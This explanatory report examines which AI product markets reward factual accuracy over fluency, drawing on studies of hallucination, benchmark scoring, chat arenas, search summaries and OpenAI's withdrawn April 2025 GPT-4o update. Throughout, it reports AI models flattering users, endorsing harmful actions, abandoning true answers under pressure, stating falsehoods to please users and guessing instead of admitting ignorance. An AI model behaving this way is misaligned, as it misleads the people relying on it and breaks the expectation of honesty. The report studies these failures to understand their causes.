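# Which AI product markets reward factual accuracy and which reward fluency

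## How to tell whether a market rewards accuracy

A market rewards accuracy if companies earn more by making their products right more often, and fluency if polished, confident answers earn them money whether or not the answers are true. Companies sell large language models as chat assistants, search engines, coding tools, aids for lawyers and doctors, companions, and customer-service agents. All of these products sometimes make false statements, but how much a false statement costs the company varies a great deal between markets, and so does the company's incentive to spend money on preventing it.

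Suppose a programmer asks a model for a short Python script that draws a timeline of bridges, and the model gives one bridge's opening date as 29 February 1900. That day did not exist, because 1900 was not a leap year. Python stops with an error when a script tries to create an invalid date, so the program crashes the first time it runs. Within seconds the programmer can see which line is wrong, and knows which tool wrote it. Fixing it takes another request, which uses more of the vendor's computing time. If this happens often enough, the programmer tries a rival tool and the vendor loses a subscription.

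The same date reads well in a search summary. Someone copies it into a printed leaflet about the bridge. Few readers remember that 1900 had no 29 February, and any complaint goes to the leaflet's writer. The vendor has already earned its revenue from the search and never hears about the mistake.

The programmer in the first case had a check that took no extra effort, but such checks catch only some kinds of error. If the bridge opened on 1 March and the model wrote 28 February, the script would run normally and draw a wrong timeline.

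### Accuracy, fluency and honesty

Accuracy is the share of a system's factual statements that are true. Fluency is how polished, confident and easy to read an answer is, whether or not it is true. Some of the bias towards fluency comes from training, before customers buy the product. Vendors commonly have people compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can receive a higher training reward than an admission of ignorance.

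The same training encourages sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user already believes or wants to hear. Human raters prefer responses that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on how reliable people find these systems. A sycophantic model might tell a neutral user that the bridge opened in 1900, but agree with a user who suggests 1905.

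A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the sources. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, gave three different dates, all wrong. Models learn spelling from text because it follows regular patterns, and their spelling mistakes fade as they get larger, but no pattern predicts an arbitrary fact like a birthday.

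*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, argues that models guess at such facts instead of admitting ignorance largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while answering "I don't know" has none. If the test also took away a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right.

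Abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", can completely change how a product looks. OpenAI's results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, show this. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Right, among questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
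| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

The older o4-mini wins narrowly on what OpenAI calls "accuracy", the share of all questions a model gets right, but loses badly on the share of statements that are true. The ranking of newer models also depends on the measure. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall whose main index scores a wrong guess lower than an abstention. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, lists late-2026 results in *All evaluations*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, at 68%, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the index, with 54 against 46 for Fable 5.1.

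The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. The report warns that abstaining too often makes a model safe but unhelpful, so the developers report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Honesty means saying what the system's evidence supports, including how unsure it is and what it did or did not do. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. Then they give the model a task that creates pressure to misstate the fact, such as writing a press statement. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the pressured statement with the belief.

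One of the test facts is that the US poverty rate was 11.4% in 2020. A system that gives this figure whenever someone asks plainly, but writes "below 5%" in a press release because the user wants good news, is dishonest even though its knowledge is accurate. If training left another system believing that China's rulers built the Great Wall mainly as a symbol, and it told everyone so, it would be honest but inaccurate.

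Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, and none was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The test also covers only outright falsehoods told under pressure, not hidden doubt or misleading omissions. But the correlation with computing means that products can become more accurate because their makers built bigger models for other reasons, so rising accuracy is weak evidence that customers are paying for it.

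Honesty is harder for a buyer to check than accuracy. Anyone with a reference book can check a date, but testing honesty requires knowing what information the system had, and even specialists often do not know that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as operationally undefined where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

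### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by how buyers learn about their quality. Phillip Nelson (1970) distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, which buyers can judge only by using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation was worthwhile if the organ was diseased, but the patient ordinarily cannot find out whether it was.

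Darby and Karni meant that knowing takes additional, costly information, not that it is impossible. Checking an AI answer can take a minute if it means looking up a date, or perhaps an afternoon if a lawyer has to go through a memo.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk of your car. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, but only a customer who can tell a worn part from a sound one can use it to check that the car needed the repair. Similarly, a link under an AI answer shows that a source exists, but the reader has to open and understand the source to learn whether it supports the answer.

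Customers who can judge for themselves seem to get different treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Physicians may differ from their patients in other ways, so their knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026) point out in *AI as a Credence Good* that an AI provider, unlike a doctor or mechanic, may not tailor its service to each customer. If experts and beginners use the same model, complaints from the experts can improve the answers that beginners get.

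One AI product can be a search good, an experience good and a credence good at once, depending on who is asking and what they ask. If a hospital tests a chat assistant on 500 questions with known answers before signing a contract, the assistant's accuracy on such questions is close to a search good for the hospital. The same assistant is an experience good for a programmer who subscribes, runs the code and finds out whether it works. A patient might ask it whether two medicines are safe together, take both and feel fine. The answer could still be wrong, since many risky combinations do no harm on most days. It is therefore a credence good for the patient, though a pharmacist might spot a mistake in it immediately.

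Credence goods also differ in whether buyers know what they need. *Contesting fake news* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2025) studies the kind where buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. The person looking up the bridge is in this position. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do about an eviction notice has a harder problem. Like the car owner with the mechanic, they do not know what they need, so they may get a true answer to the wrong question.

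According to Zhang and colleagues, users can usually observe an AI product's price, speed and interface, but its reliability often stays hidden even after use. In their formal model of two competing vendors, demand depends on perceived rather than actual quality.

### Four questions to ask of every market

Whether accuracy pays in a given market comes down to four questions:

1. Does anyone notice the error?
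2. Does the person who notices it trace it to the product?
3. Does the error then cost the vendor anything?
4. Can the buyer find a more accurate product and switch to it?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 give the noticed share, the fraction of a product's errors that someone detects and traces back to it. Tracing is easy when the user pays the vendor directly, but users often reach the product through a deployer, an organisation that provides it to its own staff or customers. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a bank's chatbot will blame the bank, which may or may not tell the vendor.

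Even after someone traces an error, the vendor may lose no money, because a user on an annual plan has already paid and the contract may rule out compensation. If the vendor owes refunds or damages, it loses money even if the customer stays, so switching matters most when lost business is the only penalty. Switching rewards accuracy only if customers move to more accurate products. Customers who can't compare error rates may leave an inaccurate product for one that sounds more confident, which punishes the first vendor without rewarding accuracy.

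### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a vendor can add a checking step that costs 1 cent per answer and cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. Each noticed error costs the vendor 5 dollars in lost business.

For every 100 answers, checking costs 1 dollar and prevents five errors. If someone noticed every error, preventing five would save the vendor 25 dollars. If someone noticed only one error in a hundred, it would save 25 cents, and the vendor would lose money by checking. The break-even point is:

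noticed share = cost of checking per answer ÷ (errors prevented per answer × loss per noticed error) = 0.01 ÷ (0.05 × 5) = 0.04

So checking pays only if users notice more than 4% of errors. This threshold is low because a loss of 5 dollars per noticed error is large compared with a cent. If the loss were 50 cents, the threshold would rise to 40%. If it were under 20 cents, checking would not pay even if users caught every error.

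The formula does not include harm to the user. A wrong answer that puts someone in hospital counts the same as a trivial one, unless the harm makes people more likely to notice the error or raises the vendor's costs.

Whether a check pays for itself also depends on what share of the errors it removes would have been noticed by users, which can be far from the product's average. Suppose one check catches impossible dates and dead links, and users would have noticed half of them. At the same prices, it saves the vendor $12.50 for each dollar spent. Another check catches subtle mistakes of law, of which users would have noticed 1%, and it saves only 25 cents per dollar. A vendor deciding on savings alone would buy only the first check. Its product would become more accurate, but the remaining errors would be the ones users are least likely to notice.

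Suppose the vendor instead skips checking and lets the model say "I don't know" to 10 of every 100 questions, which avoids the same five errors. Users see every refusal, and if each one costs the vendor 50 cents in disappointed customers, the total is 5 dollars per 100 questions. Abstaining then breaks even only if users would have noticed 20% of the errors, a higher share than checking requires.

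### What counts as evidence

Outsiders usually can't see what share of a vendor's errors get noticed or how much the vendor loses per error, so the evidence has to come from what buyers and sellers do with their money.

If customers pay more for a version that is right more often, the market may be rewarding accuracy. But the more expensive version usually does other things better too, so the price difference is convincing evidence only when the products are otherwise similar. Cancellations can show that errors drive customers away, if customers who encountered an error are compared with similar customers who did not. Refunds and contracts that pay the vendor only for correct work bear directly on question 3, because they put the vendor's own revenue at risk.

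The best way to separate the effects of accuracy and fluency is to run experiments that vary each independently and record which answers people pick. But people may choose differently in a study than when they are paying for a subscription or relying on the answer.

A vendor's statement that it values accuracy is not evidence that the market rewards accuracy. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) starts from a setting where sellers know more than buyers, some sellers are dishonest, and language becomes cheap talk. A careless vendor can claim to value accuracy as easily as a careful one. OpenAI writes that humility is one of its core values and that errors are worse than abstentions, but it also sold o4-mini, which abstained on 1% of the SimpleQA questions and got 75% of them wrong. The 52% abstention rate of gpt-5-thinking-mini is better evidence of the company's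 priorities, because a model that declines to answer half the questions risks annoying the people who asked them. That rate still doesn't show whether customers paid more for the model.

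## General chat assistants and what users prefer

People ask general chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about almost anything, from the capital of Mongolia to whether to leave a marriage. Some of the answers are easy to check, but many are never tested. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice. Such advice is a credence good, because someone who is advised not to apologise, and doesn't, never finds out what an apology would have done.

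If users can't tell whether an answer is right, the vendor's income depends on whether users like it. Several experiments from 2026 measured what users like, but all of them varied how much the assistant agreed with the user, not how accurate it was, so they are better evidence about sycophancy than about accuracy.

### When the assistant agrees less

Cheng and colleagues first measured how agreeable existing products were. They gave 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others about 11,600 messages in which people described something they had done or might do. On ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed the person's action 48% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including pasting a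 former supervisor's signature onto a document.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either backed them or sided with the forum. One of these also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeable reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

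| Outcome | Dilemma, tone varied | Dilemma, stated author varied | Live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

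The effects were smallest in the live chat, which was closest to normal use, but even there people were about 13% more inclined to return to the agreeable model. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This matters for the share of errors that users notice, because a user who mistakes agreement for objectivity has no reason to look for an error. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their ratings of it but did not protect them from its influence.

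The experiments measured what people said they intended to do after one conversation with a free product, not whether they renewed a subscription. In the live chat, nobody established who had been at fault, so the agreeable replies may not always have been less accurate. The experiments also had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, participants often read them as approval. Some of the gap may therefore reflect people's dislike of being told off rather than their enjoyment of being agreed with.

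In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also measured accuracy. They compared a baseline, GPT-5.4-mini without standing instructions, with three personas they created by giving the same model different instructions. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The two sycophantic personas had to support the user, one mildly and the other even at the expense of the facts.

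All four took a general-knowledge exam with neutral questions. They also answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept insisting on a different answer.

| Persona | Right on the neutral exam | Right after repeated pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
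| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two tests differ in difficulty, so scores are comparable only within each column. The personas had about the same knowledge but varied in how readily they gave up an answer when someone objected, so they differed more in honesty than in knowledge.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, each with one of the four personas. After statistical adjustment, the objective persona scored 0.78 points below the baseline on respect, 0.64 below on satisfaction and 0.52 below on trust, all on five-point scales. People were less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4% for the baseline.

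The discussions don't show that these people preferred false answers to true ones, because the policy questions had no agreed right answer and nobody in the discussions saw the TruthfulQA results. The instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which change people disliked.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails, got feedback from one of the personas and revised their drafts. Those with the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the baseline, but an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. If that is typical of everyday writing, a customer who tolerated the blunter assistant would have seen no benefit.

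### When the assistant agrees more

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that making assistants more flattering slightly reduced their appeal to customers, contrary to what these results might suggest.

The study gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each out of a set of 30. The tasks included splitting $3 with a stranger, investing money and estimating a tax bill, and most had real money at stake. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided immediately or first talked for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2.

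Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use it again in a later task. The researchers carried out that choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave participants some reason to answer truthfully.

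| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanted the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The fall in demand is only marginally significant, and none of the effects of extra sycophancy is large. But with about 10,000 conversations, the experiment would probably have detected any large demand for more flattery. The newer model had a much larger effect on demand. This shows that people notice some improvements other than extra agreement, but not that they were rewarding accuracy, because the newer model may have been more accurate, more pleasant to talk to or both.

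Participants also seem to have wanted information. They were more likely to ask for an AI conversation when a task was complex or had a correct answer. On tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than those who had no chat. Across all tasks, the ordinary chatbot brought people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive these people further apart. The extra-sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect in either direction.

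Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable AI made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because they compared an agreeable AI with a disapproving one and had no group without AI. An assistant can be worse for someone's judgement than a franker one and still be better than no assistant. The subject may also matter, since people may correct for flattery when estimating taxes but still enjoy it when discussing a family quarrel.

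Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether the market was moving towards more flattery by sending 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the leading products of September 2026. Every model, on average, raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the enhanced version. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The comparison covers only first replies, and a model that starts out balanced may still give way when the user pushes back, as the baseline in Naveed and Fain's test often did.

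### Do the results fit together?

The three sets of experiments mostly tested different levels of agreeableness. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, the agreeable model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so participants were in effect comparing the usual product with a stricter one.

| Experiments | Less agreement than usual products | More agreement than usual products |
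| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Lower quality ratings, trust and intention to return | Not tested |
| Naveed and Fain | Lower respect, satisfaction and trust | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Not tested | Slightly lower usefulness, enjoyment and demand |

So users' approval seems to rise as an assistant agrees with them more, up to roughly the level of current products, and then to level off or dip.

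The flat part of that curve is less certain than the rising part. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per persona in the policy discussions, with margins of error of around a quarter of a point, so they could not have detected an effect as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found. Nobody has yet tested the whole range in one experiment over months with paying customers.

If the pattern holds, it supports both Conlon and Schwardmann's claim that market forces are not pushing towards greater sycophancy and Cheng and colleagues' claim that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce it. A vendor whose model is already at the level of sycophancy users like best has no reason to change it in either direction. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have adjusted their models to that level. Or companies may have reached it unintentionally because they all train on similar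 human comparisons.

The behavior users like best may not be the most honest. In Naveed and Fain's test, adding a paragraph of instructions raised accuracy from 60% to 82% when a simulated user pressed for false answers. Real users may be less stubborn, so the gain in everyday use could be much smaller. But the change needs no retraining and almost no computing power, so if vendors leave it out, the likely reason is its effect on user satisfaction.

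### How preferences turn into rankings

Vendors also learn what people like from public voting sites, called arenas. A visitor types in a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. The site turns thousands of these votes into a ranking, using a method similar to chess ratings. Visitors can vote without checking whether the replies are accurate, so presentation can strongly influence their choices.

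*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It compares the answers' formatting, length and vocabulary, accounting for which model wrote each one. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more bold text (by one standard deviation, a typical difference) would get about 54% of the votes, or 53% after also accounting for length and language. An answer with a more varied vocabulary would get 54%, and a longer one 52%.

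In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a clear winner. This doesn't show that users prefer length itself, because longer answers may also be more complete.

Arenas try to correct for presentation with style control. Without it, the site explains each vote only by the strengths of the two models. With it, the site adds the measured differences in style:

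chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + style weight × style difference)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and the votes determine the strengths and the weight. With several features, such as length and bold text, each has a separate weight. If a model wins only because its answers contain more bold text, and bold text helps other models just as much, the calculation attributes the wins to formatting and lowers the model's strength. The arena site Arena.ai has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues, and rates answers built on web searches and citations separately.

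Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd place to 24th in Compar:IA's ranking, and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Controlling for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. However, when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with independent capability tests, they found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better. Length and headings can make an answer more useful, so removing their influence may remove some real differences in quality. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

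Style control also adjusts only for features a program can count, such as length and the amount of bold text. If two answers match on these features, it treats them as equal in style, even if one is false, flattering or very overconfident. It removes part of the reward for fluency but does not directly reward accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also show what can happen when votes are used to improve a model. They had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into an assistant, then let visitors compare the assistants. Each agent then received the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. With style control, eight of the ten models improved in human ratings relative to a reference model from NVIDIA. Their scores on capability tests barely changed, and those changes had no clear link to the changes in human ratings. The median answer from the model that gained most grew from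 61 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) to 508. The added length was not necessarily padding, since 61-token answers may well have been too short to be useful. Each agent had only a few hundred votes to learn from, far fewer than a company with millions of users can collect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI collects its own user ratings through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In April 2025 it gave these ratings more influence over training, and had to withdraw the resulting model within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, describes in unusual detail how this happened.

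In the last stages of training, a model writes answers and is adjusted to produce more of the kinds that score well on several reward signals. These signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

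Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new model with the old one, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It launched the model, giving the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions.

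OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), ChatGPT began to praise virtually any idea, including harmful ones. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

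The A/B test is some evidence against the idea that companies gain nothing from making their assistants more agreeable. But the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data, so users may have liked the new model for other reasons. They may also have enjoyed the flattery at first and tired of it later, which a short test would miss.

The withdrawal shows that a chat market can punish sycophancy, at least when it is blatant. People could see the model praising bad ideas, post examples and name the product responsible. A model that was only slightly too agreeable would have been much harder to spot, and the experiments suggest that many people would have rated it as fair.

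OpenAI promised to let problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop releases. A company needs such a rule only if it expects users to sometimes approve of a model that has these problems.

### Why tests reward guessing

Vendors compete on user approval and on benchmarks, the standard tests whose scores they publish when they launch a model. Benchmarks could make up for the errors users miss, because test writers know the right answers, but most benchmarks favour guessing, as in the birthday example.

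In a simple example, two models take a 100-question test, and both know 60 of the answers. On each of the other 40 questions, their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. The model that guesses gets 70 right and 30 wrong on average, while the one that abstains gets 60 right and none wrong. Which model scores higher depends on how many points the test deducts for a wrong answer.

| Deducted per wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that abstains |
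| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). A deduction of one point gives the 50% threshold mentioned earlier, a third of a point gives 25%, and three points give 75%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows how scoring models by accuracy discourages vendors from reducing hallucinations. The paper tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, in which the model answers each question twice and says "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the safeguard reduced wrong answers for every model, so adopting it would have made a vendor's product more reliable. It would also have lowered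 the vendor's headline score, because the share of questions answered correctly fell from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

Deducting points for wrong answers would fix this, but no single deduction suits every question, because inventing the weight limit of a lift does more harm than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. In one version, a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. In another, only right answers count, so the model should make its best guess.

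With open rubrics, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every deduction the researchers tried. Where the rubric told the models to guess, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, and Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 71% to 73%. In a new run of SimpleQA, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and its more cautious successor, GPT-5-mini, got 16.0%. The older model led because it was more willing to guess. When a rubric in the question told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, by 21.8% to 20.2%.

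The questions stated the deduction, but the models used this information poorly. With deductions of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have done.

Another limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its caution on request, but the vendor still has to decide how cautious the model should be by default. For that, it again relies on what users seem to like.

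### Do the main benchmarks now penalise wrong answers?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, largely as they stood in mid-2025, and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting ignorance. Even WildBench may score a bluff higher than "I don't know". Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to an answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which could include an admission of ignorance, and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with some factual errors or hallucinations.

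The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking of models, has since added AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall that scores a wrong guess below an abstention. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported the change in January 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version current in late 2026 gives the test 15% of the total weight, with 10% for the share of questions a model gets right and 5% for a low hallucination rate, which the firm defines as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right.

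A five per cent weight on hallucination rate is enough to change the best strategy on this test. In the example with 100 questions, guessing raises the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points, which adds 1 point to its index score. But guessing also raises its hallucination rate from 0% to 100%, because all its misses are now wrong answers rather than abstentions, and this lowers the score by 5 points. A vendor that cares about the index now has a reason to teach its model to abstain on questions of factual recall.

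Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model. But Gemini 4 Argon does not answer the most questions correctly or have the best combined score, so a vendor can still choose which result to advertise.

The rest of the index gives much less reason for caution. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions that makes up 10% of the index, deducts nothing for a wrong answer. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15%, partly scores how professional a document looks, so the index also rewards polish directly. Most of the coding and science tests count only whether the finished work passes, so a model that reports it couldn't fix a bug gets the same zero as one that submits a broken fix as finished.

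## Search and answer engines

Search engines used to answer most queries with a list of links. Many now put a summary written by a language model above the list. Google's AI Overviews are the best-known example. Answer engines such as Perplexity lead with a written answer and link to its sources.

### How search summaries work and who pays for them

When someone types a query, the search engine still ranks web pages, and a language model then writes a few sentences or paragraphs using information from some of the results. In Google's product, according to the Munich court judgment LG München I (2026), link symbols accompany parts of the text, and clicking one opens a box with the search results relevant to that part. Because the model writes its own sentences, it can merge facts about two unrelated companies or add a claim that appears on none of the pages.

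Google is free for readers and earns its money from advertisers, who typically pay when someone clicks a sponsored link. A reader who gets a wrong date has no subscription to cancel or payment to reclaim. The advertiser has no reason to complain either, because the error doesn't affect its link.

Google would lose money if a reader stopped using it, but a single reader clicks few ads. Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the desktop searches of several hundred Americans early that year for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. Those with the ordinary version of Google each made about 98 searches in two weeks. They clicked roughly 2 ads per 100 searches that produced a summary and 5 per 100 that didn't. Google would therefore lose three or four ad clicks every two weeks if a wrong summary drove one of these people away.

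On searches that normally showed an AI summary, ad clicks were just as rare when the researchers hid it, so the low rate probably comes from the kind of question people were asking. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries and got AI answers to 56% of general-knowledge queries and 51% of health queries, but only 5% of shopping queries. Most summaries therefore appeared where there was little to sell, though Google may have changed this mix since.

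### How often the summaries are right

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that makes software for detecting unsupported claims, to measure the accuracy of AI Overviews. In October 2025 and again in February 2026, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using the questions in SimpleQA, the factual test described earlier. Between the two rounds, Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 as the model that handled the most complex questions.

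The newspaper's article, reprinted as The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that the share of correct summaries rose from 85% to 91%. But among the correct ones, the share whose links did not fully support the text rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures together divides all the summaries into three groups:

| Summary | October 2025 | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
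| Correct and fully supported by its links | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Readers became more likely to get a right answer and less likely to get one they could confirm from the links.

Oumi applied a much stricter standard to support than to correctness. It counted a summary as correct if it answered the question, even if another detail was wrong. It counted a summary as fully supported only if the links backed every claim, so longer summaries were more likely to fail. If each claim had a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, 59% of summaries with five claims would pass, but only 43% of those with eight. Part of the decline could therefore come from Gemini 3 writing more. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims.

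OpenAI's GPT-5 graded whether each summary contained the right answer, and Oumi's own model checked each claim against the linked passages. People reviewed a small sample of the judgements. On 25 accurate summaries, Oumi's model had no false positives and a false negative rate of about 3%, but 25 summaries are too few to rule out a much higher error rate.

Oumi also had to assume that Gemini received only the linked passages and their page titles and URLs. If Gemini used another part of the same page, the checker could mark a well-founded claim as unsupported. Oumi sells tools for building such checkers, so it benefits when people conclude they need one.

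Google objected mainly to the questions. Its spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version of SimpleQA, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. That difference is small relative to a model's overall score, but it could account for a third of a 9% error rate.

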